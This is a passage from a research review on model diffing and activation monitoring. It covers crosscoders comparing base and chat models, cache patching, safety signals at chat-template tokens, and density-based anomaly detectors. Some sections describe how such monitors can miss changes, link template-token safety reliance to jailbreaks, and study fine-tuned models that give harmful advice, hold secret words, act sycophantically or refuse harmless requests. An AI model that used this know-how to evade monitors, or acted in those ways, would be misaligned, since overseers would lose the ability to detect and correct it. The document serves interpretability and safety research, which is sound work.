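BatchTopK training drops the L1 penalty. For a batch of n tokens, it ranks every latent on every token by f_j(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖), keeps the nk highest values and sets the rest to zero. The number of active latents can therefore vary between tokens, but it averages k. The researchers used k = 100 and tuned the L1 crosscoder to average about the same number of active latents per token.

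This reduces shrinkage because the loss no longer rewards shorter directions, so there is no pressure to remove a weak base direction that improves the reconstruction. It reduces decoupling because a split concept uses more of the limited number of firings. In the example with 10 shared tokens, the three-latent version fires 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 times and the two-latent version fires 14 + 13 = 27 times, so the three-latent version leaves 10 more firings for reconstructing something else.

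On Gemma 2 2B, the new crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents and 5 base-only latents, and only one of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6. The same pattern appeared in four other pairs of models. Two of these pairs, like the Gemma pair, consist of a base model and its chat version. The other two consist of a post-trained model and a version of it trained further, either on medical data or on reasoning with reinforcement learning.

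| Pair | L1: fine-tuned-only latents | L1: share that were false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only latents | BatchTopK: share that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, further medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | None found |
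| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | None found |

BatchTopK produced no false positives for the last two pairs because it identified no latents as chat-only. The cutoff on norm difference may have been too strict for these pairs. In the medical pair, 13 latents had ratios below 0.2 even though none had a norm difference of 0.9. For the original Gemma pair, the BatchTopK crosscoder had 301 latents with ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 for the L1 crosscoder. The count of 134 therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, the number of active latents and the cutoff, and is not an estimate of how many concepts post-training added.

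BatchTopK has its own bias, toward shared latents. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it is favored over a chat-only latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. Minder and colleagues tried to remove this bias by giving each model a separate budget. This produced more chat-only latents, but also more decoupling, and no increase in chat-specific latents.

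Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, also report that latents specific to one model tend to fire on many tokens and mix several meanings, which makes them hard to interpret. Minder and colleagues likewise found that these latents often fired more frequently than shared ones. In their L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by the artefacts were the hardest for an automated test to interpret, but in their BatchTopK crosscoder, chat-only latents were about equally interpretable whatever their ratios.

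### Turning a base state into a chat state

Low ratios show that the base activations lack a component, but not that the component affects what the chat model writes. To test this, Minder and colleagues built hybrid activations. They ran both models on the same text, took the base activation at layer 13, added the chat directions of a chosen set S of latents, and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model:

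h_S = h_base + Σ_{j∈S} f_j d_j^chat

They then measured the KL divergence between the hybrid's next-token probabilities and those of the ordinary chat model. KL divergence is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The test used 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model. The researchers reported averages for the full answers and for tokens 2 to 10, leaving out the first token to allow a separate comparison. With the base activation unchanged, the divergence was more than three times as high on tokens 2 to 10 as over the full answers.

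Using all the latents replaces the reconstructed part of the base activation with the chat model's version and keeps the base model's reconstruction error, giving ĥ_chat + (h_base − ĥ_base). This reduced the divergence by 59% over full answers and by 78% on the early tokens. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well, so the L1 crosscoder had captured much the same difference in behaviour, and the only error was in which latents were labelled as responsible for it.

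The researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest norm differences, to match the number of chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder, and split them in half by norm difference. On the early tokens, the higher half reduced the divergence by 50% and the lower half by 6%. The higher half made up about 2% of the dictionary but achieved nearly two thirds of the whole dictionary's reduction.

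In the L1 crosscoder, by contrast, the half with the higher norm differences did no better than the other half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same latents by latent scaling instead picked out a half that nearly matched the best BatchTopK half. This is good evidence that latent scaling measures something real, because calculating the ratios doesn't involve the later layers of the chat model.

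But the crosscoders missed much of the behavioural difference between the models. In another hybrid, the researchers kept the base reconstruction and added the chat model's error, which is the part of its activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. This reduced the divergence slightly more than using all the latents had over full answers, but less than half as much on the early tokens. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained 87% of the variance in the chat activations, yet the remaining 13% contained at least as much of the behavioural difference over a full answer as its latents did.

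Each part can remove more than half of the divergence because, for small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. Removing half of a difference therefore removes about three quarters of the divergence. By the same rule, a 59% reduction could mean that the latents covered only about 36% of the difference in the output. The rule is approximate, but it suggests that the percentages are not shares of what post-training changed.

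The hybrids, which are base activations with chat components added, may themselves be typical of neither model. The results show that the chat model's later layers respond to them more as they would to real chat activations, which makes them more natural in the sense that concerns processing.

### What the chat-specific latents represent

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents have clear meanings that fit an assistant's job. The researchers tested their interpretations with pairs of prompts that differ in one respect.

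| Latent responds to | Prompt with a strong response | Similar prompt with a weak response |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the model's own experience | "When were you scared?" (57.1) | "When are people scared?" (15.7) |
| Requests for information the model cannot access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4) | "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) |
| Requests for detail | A detailed apple cake recipe (82.2) | A one-sentence apple cake recipe (0) |

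Several latents are involved in refusal. One fires at 75.8 on a question about building a bomb, another fires at 47.9 on a hostile remark about French people, and neither fires on the other's prompt. When the researchers added the first latent while the model answered a question about making cheese, the model replied that it could not give instructions because the process was too complex. Adding the second at five times its maximum strength produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases the model still went on to talk about cheese.

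About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens. In the hybrid test, copying the chat model's activations into the base states at only those tokens worked at least as well as using the best half of the latents.

Some of these concepts are less exclusive to the chat model than others. The latent for personal questions has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, only just below the cutoff, whereas one that fires after the model has refused a request has a ratio of 0.06. The base model therefore has a fair amount of whatever the personal-question latent represents, which is plausible because pretraining text is full of people asking each other about their feelings. Even the highest norm difference among the latents that Minder and colleagues describe in detail is 0.953, so the base direction for that latent is still about 9% as long as the chat direction.

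### A new concept, or an old one in a new place?

A chat-specific latent identifies a component of the chat model's activations that the base model's activations mostly lack on the same text. This is more informative about naturalness than a good reconstruction score. Such components could cause the false alarms expected from a monitor calibrated on the base model. Researchers can also use the latent to identify what a base activation would lack if it were patched into the chat model at that position.

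Minder and colleagues say that crosscoders cannot show whether post-training created a latent or only changed when an existing one fires. One reason is that, in the formula for latent scaling, a token on which the latent does not fire has f_i = 0 and contributes nothing to β. Latent scaling therefore tests for the concept in the base model only on tokens where the chat-only latent fires.

Suppose the base model represents formal apologies with a direction that appears when it reads business letters, and after post-training the chat model uses the same direction on harmful requests. The base activations for those requests would have no component along this direction. A chat-only latent that fires only on harmful requests would then have both ratios equal to 0 and count as chat-specific, even though the base model already used the direction. The pairs of chat-only and base-only latents that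 shared a direction but fired in different contexts suggest that something like this does happen, at least in the L1 crosscoder.

The results on chat-specific latents are therefore compatible with feature drift. If post-training mostly made old features active on new texts, crosscoders would still find components that are absent from the base model on those texts. To show that a direction is new, a researcher would have to search the base model's activations on a wide range of other texts, including texts on which the chat-only latent never fires. Even then, the search might miss a rare use of the direction.

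Whether a direction is new to the chat model matters more for some standards of naturalness than for others. A refusal state is atypical of the base model on a harmful request whether or not the base model already has the direction. But if it does, some other text might bring the base model close to the same state, which would then be less unusual relative to a reference built from a wider collection of text. Minder and colleagues studied only the middle layers of fairly small models, so their counts may not carry over to other layers or larger models.

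### Reserving latents for each model

In a standard crosscoder, whether a latent belongs to one model becomes clear only after training. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, decide it beforehand. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents, and fixes the other model's weights at zero for each exclusive set. The reconstruction loss becomes

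‖h_A − ĥ_A(A's latents + shared latents)‖² + ‖h_B − ĥ_B(B's latents + shared latents)‖²

A latent reserved for model A gets no training signal from errors in model B, so nothing pulls it towards becoming shared.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the dedicated-feature crosscoder on artificial activations built from 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one of the two simulated models. It recovered more of these exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. Every design learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter with dedicated features. The dedicated-feature crosscoder also generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts stored in an exclusive set. They accept this because, in a safety audit, missing a feature is worse than raising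 a false alarm that later tests can rule out.

The comparisons of real models used pairs with different architectures, such as the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and reserved 5% of the latents for features exclusive to one model. One Qwen latent controlled alignment with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party, and a Llama latent controlled claims of American exceptionalism. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in all five training runs, and the American exceptionalism feature in four. In another pair, a latent exclusive to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals over copyright. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour.

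The design sets an exclusive latent's direction in the other model to zero, so the zero is not evidence that the other model lacks the feature. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore test exclusivity separately. They fit a linear map between the two models' activations, use it to carry a latent's direction into the other model, steer both models, and have a language model compare the effects. If the effects differ, the feature has no obvious counterpart that a linear map can find. By this measure, their crosscoder's exclusive latents were more exclusive than the most one-sided latents of a standard crosscoder.

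They also caution that the results concern how a model represents a concept, not whether it has the concept. Llama may encode the Communist Party's positions accurately without having a single direction that controls agreement with them.

It is unclear how well the design works for base and chat models. In preliminary comparisons of base models with fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken ran into "mirror features", a problem known from earlier work. The name suggests that the same feature appears in both exclusive sets, much as in latent decoupling. Base and chat models share so much that such duplicates could be common. A latent's zero weights alone would not show that it was chat-specific, but latent scaling could help find the duplicates.

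### Training on the difference itself

The effects of narrow fine-tuning are hard for a standard crosscoder to capture because the activations may change only slightly and on few tokens. Suppose the activations have a total variance of 100, and fine-tuning moves the activation on one token in 100 by a distance of 1. Leaving out this change adds 0.01 to the average squared error, or 0.01% of the variance. With a limited number of active latents, training will use them for something more common.

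Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that asks the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two activations:

L_Δ = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ_{j not shared} f_j (d_j^ft − d_j^base)‖²

Here "ft" means the fine-tuned model. If the two models' activations otherwise differ by an average squared distance of 0.01, the rare change in the example makes up half of this term instead of 0.01% of the variance.

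The researchers reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared latents and exclude those from the new term, so that the other 80% have to account for the differences. More of the shared latents are allowed to be active, because they do most of the ordinary reconstruction. The training text also changes, with both models processing answers to the same kinds of general prompts. The original model writes half of these answers and the fine-tuned model writes the other half, which brings out what fine-tuning changed without requiring access to the fine-tuning data. The main experiments did include that data where it was available, but leaving it out made little difference in two cases the researchers checked.

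Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with known peculiarities, such as a false belief about baking, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. For each model, they took the three latents with the most one-sided lengths, steered the model with them and examined the texts that activated them most strongly. At least one latent passed these checks in all ten models. The next best method, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' crosscoder with designated shared features, succeeded in six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded in four or five. The count is uncertain because the paper gives both figures for one of them.

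Not all ten successes were equally clear. In a model that had learned to prefer cats from training on number sequences, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, though it worked better when the prompt asked about favourite animals. To check for false alarms, the researchers compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each latent, they divided the length of the fine-tuned direction by the sum of both directions' lengths, so equal lengths give 0.5. All the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none passed the other checks. This is reassuring, but two identical models are an easy case. Comparing two models fine-tuned on harmless data would test whether the method can tell important changes from trivial ones.

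These results are of little use for comparing base models with chat models, because what Kassem and colleagues call the base model is usually already a chat model, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The fine-tuned version differs from it only in the narrow training. The latents they find are also less exclusive to one model than the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were supposed to be. In one run without the fine-tuning data, the most one-sided latent had a value of 52.5, apparently a percentage, which would make the original model's direction about 90% as long as the fine-tuned model's.

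Steering the original models gives another reason to doubt that these latents represent something only the fine-tuned model has. Adding the latent for the false belief about baking made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend an oven temperature of 450°F, which it normally denies. Adding the latent for harmful advice made the original models give harmful advice. Their later layers could therefore already turn these directions into the new behaviour, even though ordinary prompting did not produce it.

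## How much of the difference comes from the chat format?

In normal use, a chat model reads text inside a chat template and a base model reads plain documents, so part of the difference between their activations can come from the template. A comparison that changes the weights, the text and the template together can't show how large that part is.

### Eight possible references

The weights can be base or chat, the text can be web pages or conversations, and the layout can be plain or formatted with a chat template. These choices give eight possible reference distributions, and published studies have used at least seven of them.

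| Weights | Text | Layout | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Web | Plain | Lieberum and colleagues' base dictionaries |
| Base | Web | Templated | Apparently none |
| Base | Conversation | Plain | Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder, with plain words marking the turns |
| Base | Conversation | Templated | Minder and colleagues' crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B |
| Chat | Web | Plain | The 2024 transfer test on The Pile |
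| Chat | Web | Templated | Lieberum and colleagues' chat dictionaries |
| Chat | Conversation | Plain | Kissane and colleagues' crosscoder |
| Chat | Conversation | Templated | Minder and colleagues' crosscoder |

The examples come from different models, layers and dictionaries, so subtracting one row from another would not isolate the effect of the chat format. Minder and colleagues ran one pair of models on both web pages and conversations, but only the conversations used the chat template, so text and layout changed together. Galichin and colleagues found that chat text raised the FVU about twice as much as chat weights did, but they did not measure the effect of layout separately either.

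Changing only the weights gives the cleanest comparison, because every token has a counterpart in the other model. If only the layout changes, each word still has a counterpart but moves to a later position, and the template's tokens have no counterpart. Changing the text leaves no matching tokens, so only the two distributions of activations can be compared.

Even with all eight cells filled for one model, the share of the difference due to format could depend on whether the template is added before or after the weights are changed. Suppose the average activation along some direction, measured on the words of a conversation, is 0 for the base model in plain layout and 0.5 with the template. For the chat model, it is 1 in plain layout and 3 with the template. The total difference between the base model in plain layout and the chat model in its template is 3. Adding the template before changing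 the weights accounts for 0.5 of this, or 17%. Adding it afterward accounts for 2, or 67%.

The gap between the two answers is an interaction, meaning that the chat model responds to the template more strongly than the base model does. We would expect a large interaction if post-training teaches a model to act as an assistant when the template is present. If the interaction is large, a comparison in plain layout, such as the 2024 transfer test, could underestimate how much post-training has changed the activations that occur in deployment.

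### Chat activations at template tokens only

Minder and colleagues ran a narrower experiment to measure how much of the effect of the weights lies at the template's positions. Both models read the same templated conversations, so the layout never changed. The researchers suspected these positions because about 40% of the 134 chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens.

They reused their hybrid test at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, this time choosing the activation by position:

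h_template = h_chat at a template token, and h_base at any other token

The hybrid's predictions had a KL divergence from the ordinary chat model's of 0.239 over full answers and 0.507 over the first nine tokens measured. If these figures use natural logarithms, a token drawn from the hybrid's predictions was, on geometric average, about 1.3 times as probable under the hybrid as under the ordinary chat model over full answers, and about 1.7 times as probable over those first nine tokens.

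Both results are as good as or slightly better than those from adding the more chat-specific half of the selected latents at every position. Adding that half reduced the early divergence by 50%, so the early divergence with no patch must have been around 1. The unpatched divergence over full answers was less than a third of that. By this rough estimate, using chat activations at the template tokens removed about half of the divergence early in the answer, but at most about 30% over the full answer.

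Half of the early divergence is a lot for so few positions, since Gemma's format puts at most nine tokens around a single request. The measurement also leaves out the first token of each answer. The model predicts that token from the last template token, where the hybrid is identical to the chat model's activation, so the divergence there would be close to zero. Leaving out the first token may understate how much the template positions matter in practice, because the first word can settle whether an answer is a refusal.

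Minder and colleagues repeated the experiment on 700,000 tokens of LMSYS-Chat-1M, in which other models had written the answers, and found a similar pattern. They also point out that much of the divergence remains after the patch.

The result does not show that the template's tokens are special in themselves, because by layer 13 the activation at the last template token already contains information that earlier layers have gathered from the request, and the patch copies all of it. Laubrock also found the change after the text to be judged, in prompts with no template. Some of the concentration may therefore occur at whatever tokens come just before an answer. A useful control would be to copy chat activations into only the last few words of the request.

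The 40% is also hard to interpret without the same figure for the shared latents. If 30% of those also fired mainly on template tokens, the chat-only latents would differ little from them in this respect.

### When the base model does not know the template

Another reason for caution is that the base model's activations at template tokens may be atypical of the base model itself. A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a learned vector. If a template token never occurs in the pretraining text, the model gets little or no training on it, and the token's embedding may be close to arbitrary until post-training.

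Minder and colleagues found that Llama's base and chat models had very different embeddings for some template tokens, so they replaced the marker that opens a turn's header with a pair of line breaks, and the markers that close the header and the turn with "####". Gemma's embeddings did not require these replacements, although Kissane and colleagues had avoided Gemma's template because it often broke the base model.

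Faulty base activations would change how we should interpret the template experiment. The experiment replaces the activations most likely to be faulty, so some of the improvement could come from repairing them rather than from adding anything specific to an assistant. Similarly, a latent that fires on template tokens could be classified as chat-specific just because the base model has no sensible state on those tokens.

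Repeating the experiment with replacement tokens that both models were trained on, such as "####", would help separate these explanations. But the chat model was not trained to treat "####" as the end of a turn, so the new layout would differ from the format it is deployed with. There may be no layout that is ordinary for both models, unless the pretraining data already contained the chat template.

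Conversations in the pretraining data narrow the gap. A base model that has read many dialogues has ordinary states for questions, answers and changes of speaker. If some of those dialogues used the template's tokens, the model also has useful embeddings for those tokens. Galichin and colleagues suspect that such conversations explain why Qwen2.5's reconstruction error hardly changed on chat text, but they did not test this.

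Base models also predict much of what an assistant writes once an answer is under way. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues in which the base model's predictions agreed with the aligned model's answer at most positions, and the tokens that differed were mostly stylistic. This fits the high divergence that Minder and colleagues measured at the start of an answer, before the text makes clear what kind of document it is.

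Whether a chat state counts as unusual can therefore depend on which base model is used as the standard. Two base models with the same architecture could yield different results if one was trained on many more conversations.

### Exchanging stored states between models that know the template

Loos and Eberle's experiments largely avoid the problem of unfamiliar tokens, because both models in each pair are chat models. They started from instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuned each one separately on 12 narrow tasks using LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the existing weights. They call each starting model the base model, but it has already been post-trained, so their results do not fill any of the base-weights rows in the table.

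As a model writes, each new token draws on earlier ones through vectors called keys and values, which the attention layers compute once per token and store in the KV cache. Loos and Eberle ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompt and gave one model the other's cache. Patching the residual stream at one layer leaves the keys and values from the layers below untouched. Exchanging the cache replaces everything that later tokens can read from the patched positions. (Most layers of Qwen3.5 store a summary of fixed size instead, and the results there were similar.)

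The patch covered either all of the prompt except its last token, the whole prompt, or the whole prompt and the answer. Each task had between 43 and 150 test prompts, with 20 answers to each prompt.

The original models took on many of the new behaviours when they used the fine-tuned models' caches. Conventions such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests generally transferred well. Harmful tendencies transferred substantially. The original Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 0% of the time, and a version fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave them 7.2% of the time. When the original used the fine-tuned version's cache throughout, it gave them 4.8% of the time. New skills, such as extracting records in a fixed format, mostly did not transfer.

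The reverse swap, giving a fine-tuned model the original model's cache, removed most of the conventions and harmful tendencies. The skills held up better, though two weakened when the swap included the answer.

To find the positions responsible, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time and measured how close the model's predictions came to those of the original and the fine-tuned model. For several behaviours in Qwen2.5, including German answers and two kinds of harmful advice, much of the change occurred within the system prompt, concentrated at some of the template tokens and at the name "Qwen". Extending the patch through the user's request added little. The template tokens between the request and the answer shifted the predictions further, moderately for most conventions and by a large amount for the harmful tendencies and sycophancy.

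This is better evidence than the hybrid of base and chat activations that template positions matter, because the template was not new to either model. Loos and Eberle point out that the important tokens were identical in every training example, and suggest that fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to positions where the tokens never vary. On this account, the template matters because it is constant, which would explain why an ordinary name in a fixed system prompt had a similar effect.

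Other cited work also suggests that particular token positions matter. Zhao and colleagues found that behaviours that generalised narrowly depended on the system prompt and the tokens that open the user's turn, while those that generalised broadly depended on the tokens that open the assistant's turn. In another paper, a training penalty reduced unwanted generalisation by keeping the keys and values at template positions close to the original model's.

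Chat training also repeats one template across a huge number of examples, so the same mechanism could operate there. But Loos and Eberle found that models relied less on their cache when training used higher learning rates or updated all the weights. Chat training usually updates all the weights and uses far more data than these narrow tasks, so a smaller share of its effect could lie at template positions than their main results suggest.

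### Safety decisions in the template region

Refusals give a practical reason to treat template positions as a separate reference. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the fixed tokens between a user's request and the start of the answer. They conclude that the safety decisions of many aligned models rely too heavily on information gathered at these tokens. They link this reliance to jailbreaks (attacks that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse) and report that detaching the safety mechanism from these tokens is a promising defence.

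*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear classifier can easily read a safety signal from activations at the tokens that open the assistant's turn. This held for Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models, among others. The researchers also inserted these tokens partway through answers. The further a harmful answer had progressed, the more clearly the activations at the inserted tokens showed that it was harmful.

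A comparison of base and chat weights on plain text would leave out the positions where these studies find the safety signal. A researcher who relied on it could greatly underestimate how much post-training had changed the processing of harmful requests.

A chat model's activation on a token from its own template can still be unusual if the token appears in an unusual place. The inserted tokens open an assistant's turn, which does not normally happen in the middle of an answer, so a monitor calibrated on normal conversations might flag them as anomalies. Yet the activations at these tokens are informative, and more so the later the token comes in a harmful answer. A reference for template tokens should therefore account for where in the conversation they occur.

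### Dictionaries trained on chat-formatted data

The text and layout used to train a dictionary affect what it can represent. Lieberum and colleagues' chat dictionaries were trained on the right template tokens but on little of the text that normally surrounds them. Gemma Scope 2 used full conversations, which are closer to what a chat model processes in deployment.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Block*, compared ways of preparing the data used to train dictionaries for seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They trained each dictionary on about 41 million tokens. One set used text from The Pile and another used text from a collection of 4.8 million conversations, both joined end to end and cut into blocks of 2,048 tokens. Their own method, FAST, puts each of the same conversations in the model's chat template and runs it through the model separately.

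Joining texts end to end creates an odd layout, because a conversation about tax can begin just after one about cooking, and attention lets the first affect the activations of the second. Li and colleagues treat this influence as noise in the training signal. They define a signal-to-noise ratio for the gradient, the quantity that tells training how to adjust the dictionary:

GSNR = ‖μ‖² / (σ²_signal + σ²_leak)

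Here μ is the average gradient, σ²_signal is its ordinary variance and σ²_leak is the variance added by unrelated text. The measured ratio was 0.50 for FAST and 0.26 for training on blocks. If the average gradient were the same in both cases, the total variance would be 0.50 / 0.26 ≈ 1.9 times as high with blocks as with FAST, so the unrelated text would add nearly as much variance as the ordinary variance. The formula assumes that the effect of the unrelated text averages out to zero and is uncorrelated with the clean gradient. If it did not average out, the dictionary would also learn systematically different features.

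In the main comparison, FAST reduced the reconstruction error from 5.20 to 0.65 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, the error fell by a factor of about 95. Such a large difference may be due in large part to the very large activations that many models have at the start of a sequence. Cutting 41 million tokens into blocks of 2,048 gives only about 20,000 sequence starts to learn from, whereas FAST provides one for every conversation, and nearly 97% of the conversations fit within a block.

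Li and colleagues' method of calculating the error adds to this effect. They average over the tokens of each sequence and then over the sequences, so a single token with a large error matters more in a short sequence. If the squared error is 10,000 at the first token and 1 at every other, the average is about 101 for a sequence of 100 tokens and about 6 for one of 2,000. With short conversations, the score could therefore depend mainly on a dictionary's error on the first token.

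The gain in interpretability is harder to explain this way. On the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, 21.1% of the FAST dictionary's features counted as high quality, compared with 7.0% and 10.2% for the two kinds of block training. Those two differ in their text, since one uses The Pile and the other uses conversations. FAST also uses conversations but processes each one separately, and it may change the layout too, since Li and colleagues describe the template as part of their method. Running conversations separately without the template would show how much the template contributes.

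Differences in scale make the different kinds of dictionary harder to compare. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trains dictionaries with 4,096 latents for aligned models, using 200,000 tokens of UltraChat conversations. The base-model dictionary in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* has 2.1 million latents and was trained on 136 billion tokens. A very large dictionary could represent a chat model better than a tiny one, even if only the tiny one was trained on the right text.

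### Reasoning text, tool calls and long runs

There is much less evidence on other deployment formats. Ward and colleagues ran a base model and a reasoning model on the same reasoning traces, but they looked only at the direction involved in backtracking. Minder and colleagues trained the crosscoders for their pair of reasoning models on 50 million tokens each of conversations and mathematical reasoning.

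With BatchTopK training, that pair had only 22 latents with scaling ratios below 0.6, compared with 2,035 for the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The further reinforcement learning that separates the two models therefore seems to have added little that the crosscoder could detect. Both models could already reason at length, so the result does not show how far a reasoning model's states are from those of its base model. The study also mixed reasoning text with conversation, so the counts do not separate their effects.

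None of these studies separately measures tool calls or long agent runs, in which a model takes many steps and reads the results of its actions. Such runs add text that neither the user nor the model wrote, often enclosed in separate markers. They can also be far longer than the sequences used for existing dictionaries. The UltraChat dictionaries used sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Li and colleagues cut off conversations at 8,192.

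Chat length alone may matter, because the safety signal at the assistant's header tokens grows as a harmful answer continues. A baseline built from short chats could therefore be too narrow for the later steps of a long run.

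## What happens when a density model fitted to one model judges the other's activations?

A density model estimates how probable each activation is under a reference distribution, which reconstruction error cannot measure. If it is fitted to the base model's activations and applied to the chat model's, a low probability could mean that a state is abnormal, or only that post-training has shifted the whole distribution.

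### Distance in thousands of dimensions

The simplest density model is a Gaussian. A researcher fits it by calculating the mean μ and covariance Σ of a set of activations, then scores a new activation x by its Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Weighting by Σ⁻¹ removes the correlations and rescales every direction to a standard deviation of 1. In one dimension, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In d dimensions, D² is a sum of d squares that each average 1, so a typical state lies about √d from the mean.

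| Dimensions | Typical distance from the mean | Share of ordinary states beyond a distance of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 14% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 95% |
| 4,096 | 64 | Practically all |

In 4,096 dimensions, almost all ordinary states lie between 62 and 66 from the mean. A threshold of about 65.2 would flag the farthest 5%. A state within 2 of the mean would be far more suspicious than one at 64, because a Gaussian with this many dimensions essentially never produces a state that close.

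This mistake can occur in software. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an open-source library for studying reward models, which score a chat model's answers during post-training. One of its tools, built in response to Grant and colleagues' findings on edited states, fits a Gaussian to each component's ordinary activations. It then measures each patched activation's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian and, by default, flags any distance above 2.

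Nadaf tested the library on two reward models built on Llama models with 4,096-dimensional activations. Neither the paper nor the *reward-lens* package page mentions rescaling the distance or the threshold. If the code follows the description, it will flag practically every activation, patched or not. The tool then labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if it changes the reward gap between the better and worse answer by at least 10%, and "harmless" otherwise. With everything flagged, the label would depend only on effect size, so the large-effect patches that matter most to an experiment would always be labeled "pernicious".

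Dividing D by √d would fix the scale. Setting the threshold at a percentile of held-out ordinary activations is safer, since real activations are not exactly Gaussian.

Small samples cause a separate problem. A covariance calculated from n activations has variance in at most n − 1 directions. Nadaf's experiments used about 1,390 answers per model, so a Gaussian fitted to those would have no variance in most of the 4,096 directions, and Σ would have no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the variance in every direction. That constant then determines how much the score changes with movement in directions the sample missed.

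### What a base Gaussian makes of chat activations

Suppose a researcher fits the Gaussian to base activations, with mean μ_b and covariance Σ_b, and applies it to chat activations with mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c. The average squared distance is

E[D²] = tr(Σ_b⁻¹ Σ_c) + (μ_c − μ_b)ᵀ Σ_b⁻¹ (μ_c − μ_b)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The first term depends on the spread of the chat activations and equals d if the two covariances match. The second measures how far the mean has moved. In 4,096 dimensions, D² varies among ordinary base activations with a standard deviation of about 90, which gives these invented cases a scale:

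| How chat differs from base | Average D² | Change, in standard deviations of D² |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 4,096 | 0 |
| Mean moves by 3 along one direction | 4,105 | +0.1 |
| Mean moves by 0.5 along every direction | 5,120 | +11 |
| 10% more variance in every direction | 4,506 | +4.5 |
| 10% less variance in every direction | 3,686 | −4.5 |

A shift of 3 along one direction clearly separated the base and chat models in the one-dimensional example, but it barely affects the distance once the other 4,095 directions are included. A small shift in all of them would trigger an alarm on nearly every token. A monitor that uses this distance could therefore miss a change confined to a few chat-specific directions, yet react strongly to a diffuse change that hardly affects the model's behaviour.

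Measuring fewer directions avoids the dilution. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) takes the last-token activations of a set of safe prompts, finds the direction in which they vary most, and scores a new prompt by the angle between its activation and that direction. A single angle does not grow with the number of dimensions, but it leaves out most of the information in the activation.

### The Generative Latent Prior

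A Gaussian describes only the mean and covariance, and real activations have more structure than that. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a more flexible density model, the Generative Latent Prior. It is a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps.

Its training objective is called flow matching. Each activation z₀ is first standardised, so that every coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training then draws random noise ε and a mixing level t between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

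z_t = (1 − t) z₀ + t ε

The network receives z_t and t and predicts the velocity u = ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. The diffusion loss is the squared error of this prediction. To generate an activation, the sampler starts with pure noise at t = 1 and repeatedly moves to a slightly smaller level t′, using the predicted velocity û:

z_t′ = z_t + û · (t′ − t)

Luo and colleagues trained the prior on one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama base model reading FineWeb documents. They used every position except the start of the sequence. The prior's standard for a normal activation is therefore one that a base model produces on plainly formatted web text. It handles each activation separately, so it can't learn that a state is normal at one position in a conversation and strange at another.

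To check the samples, they used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets of activations:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Two finite samples of real activations never match exactly, so the distance between them sets a floor. The table compares that floor with the distances from real activations to those the prior generated from pure noise and to SAE reconstructions of real activations.

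| Source model | Real against real | Largest prior | SAE reconstructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.99 |
| Llama 8B | 2.60 | 5.93 | 6.91 |

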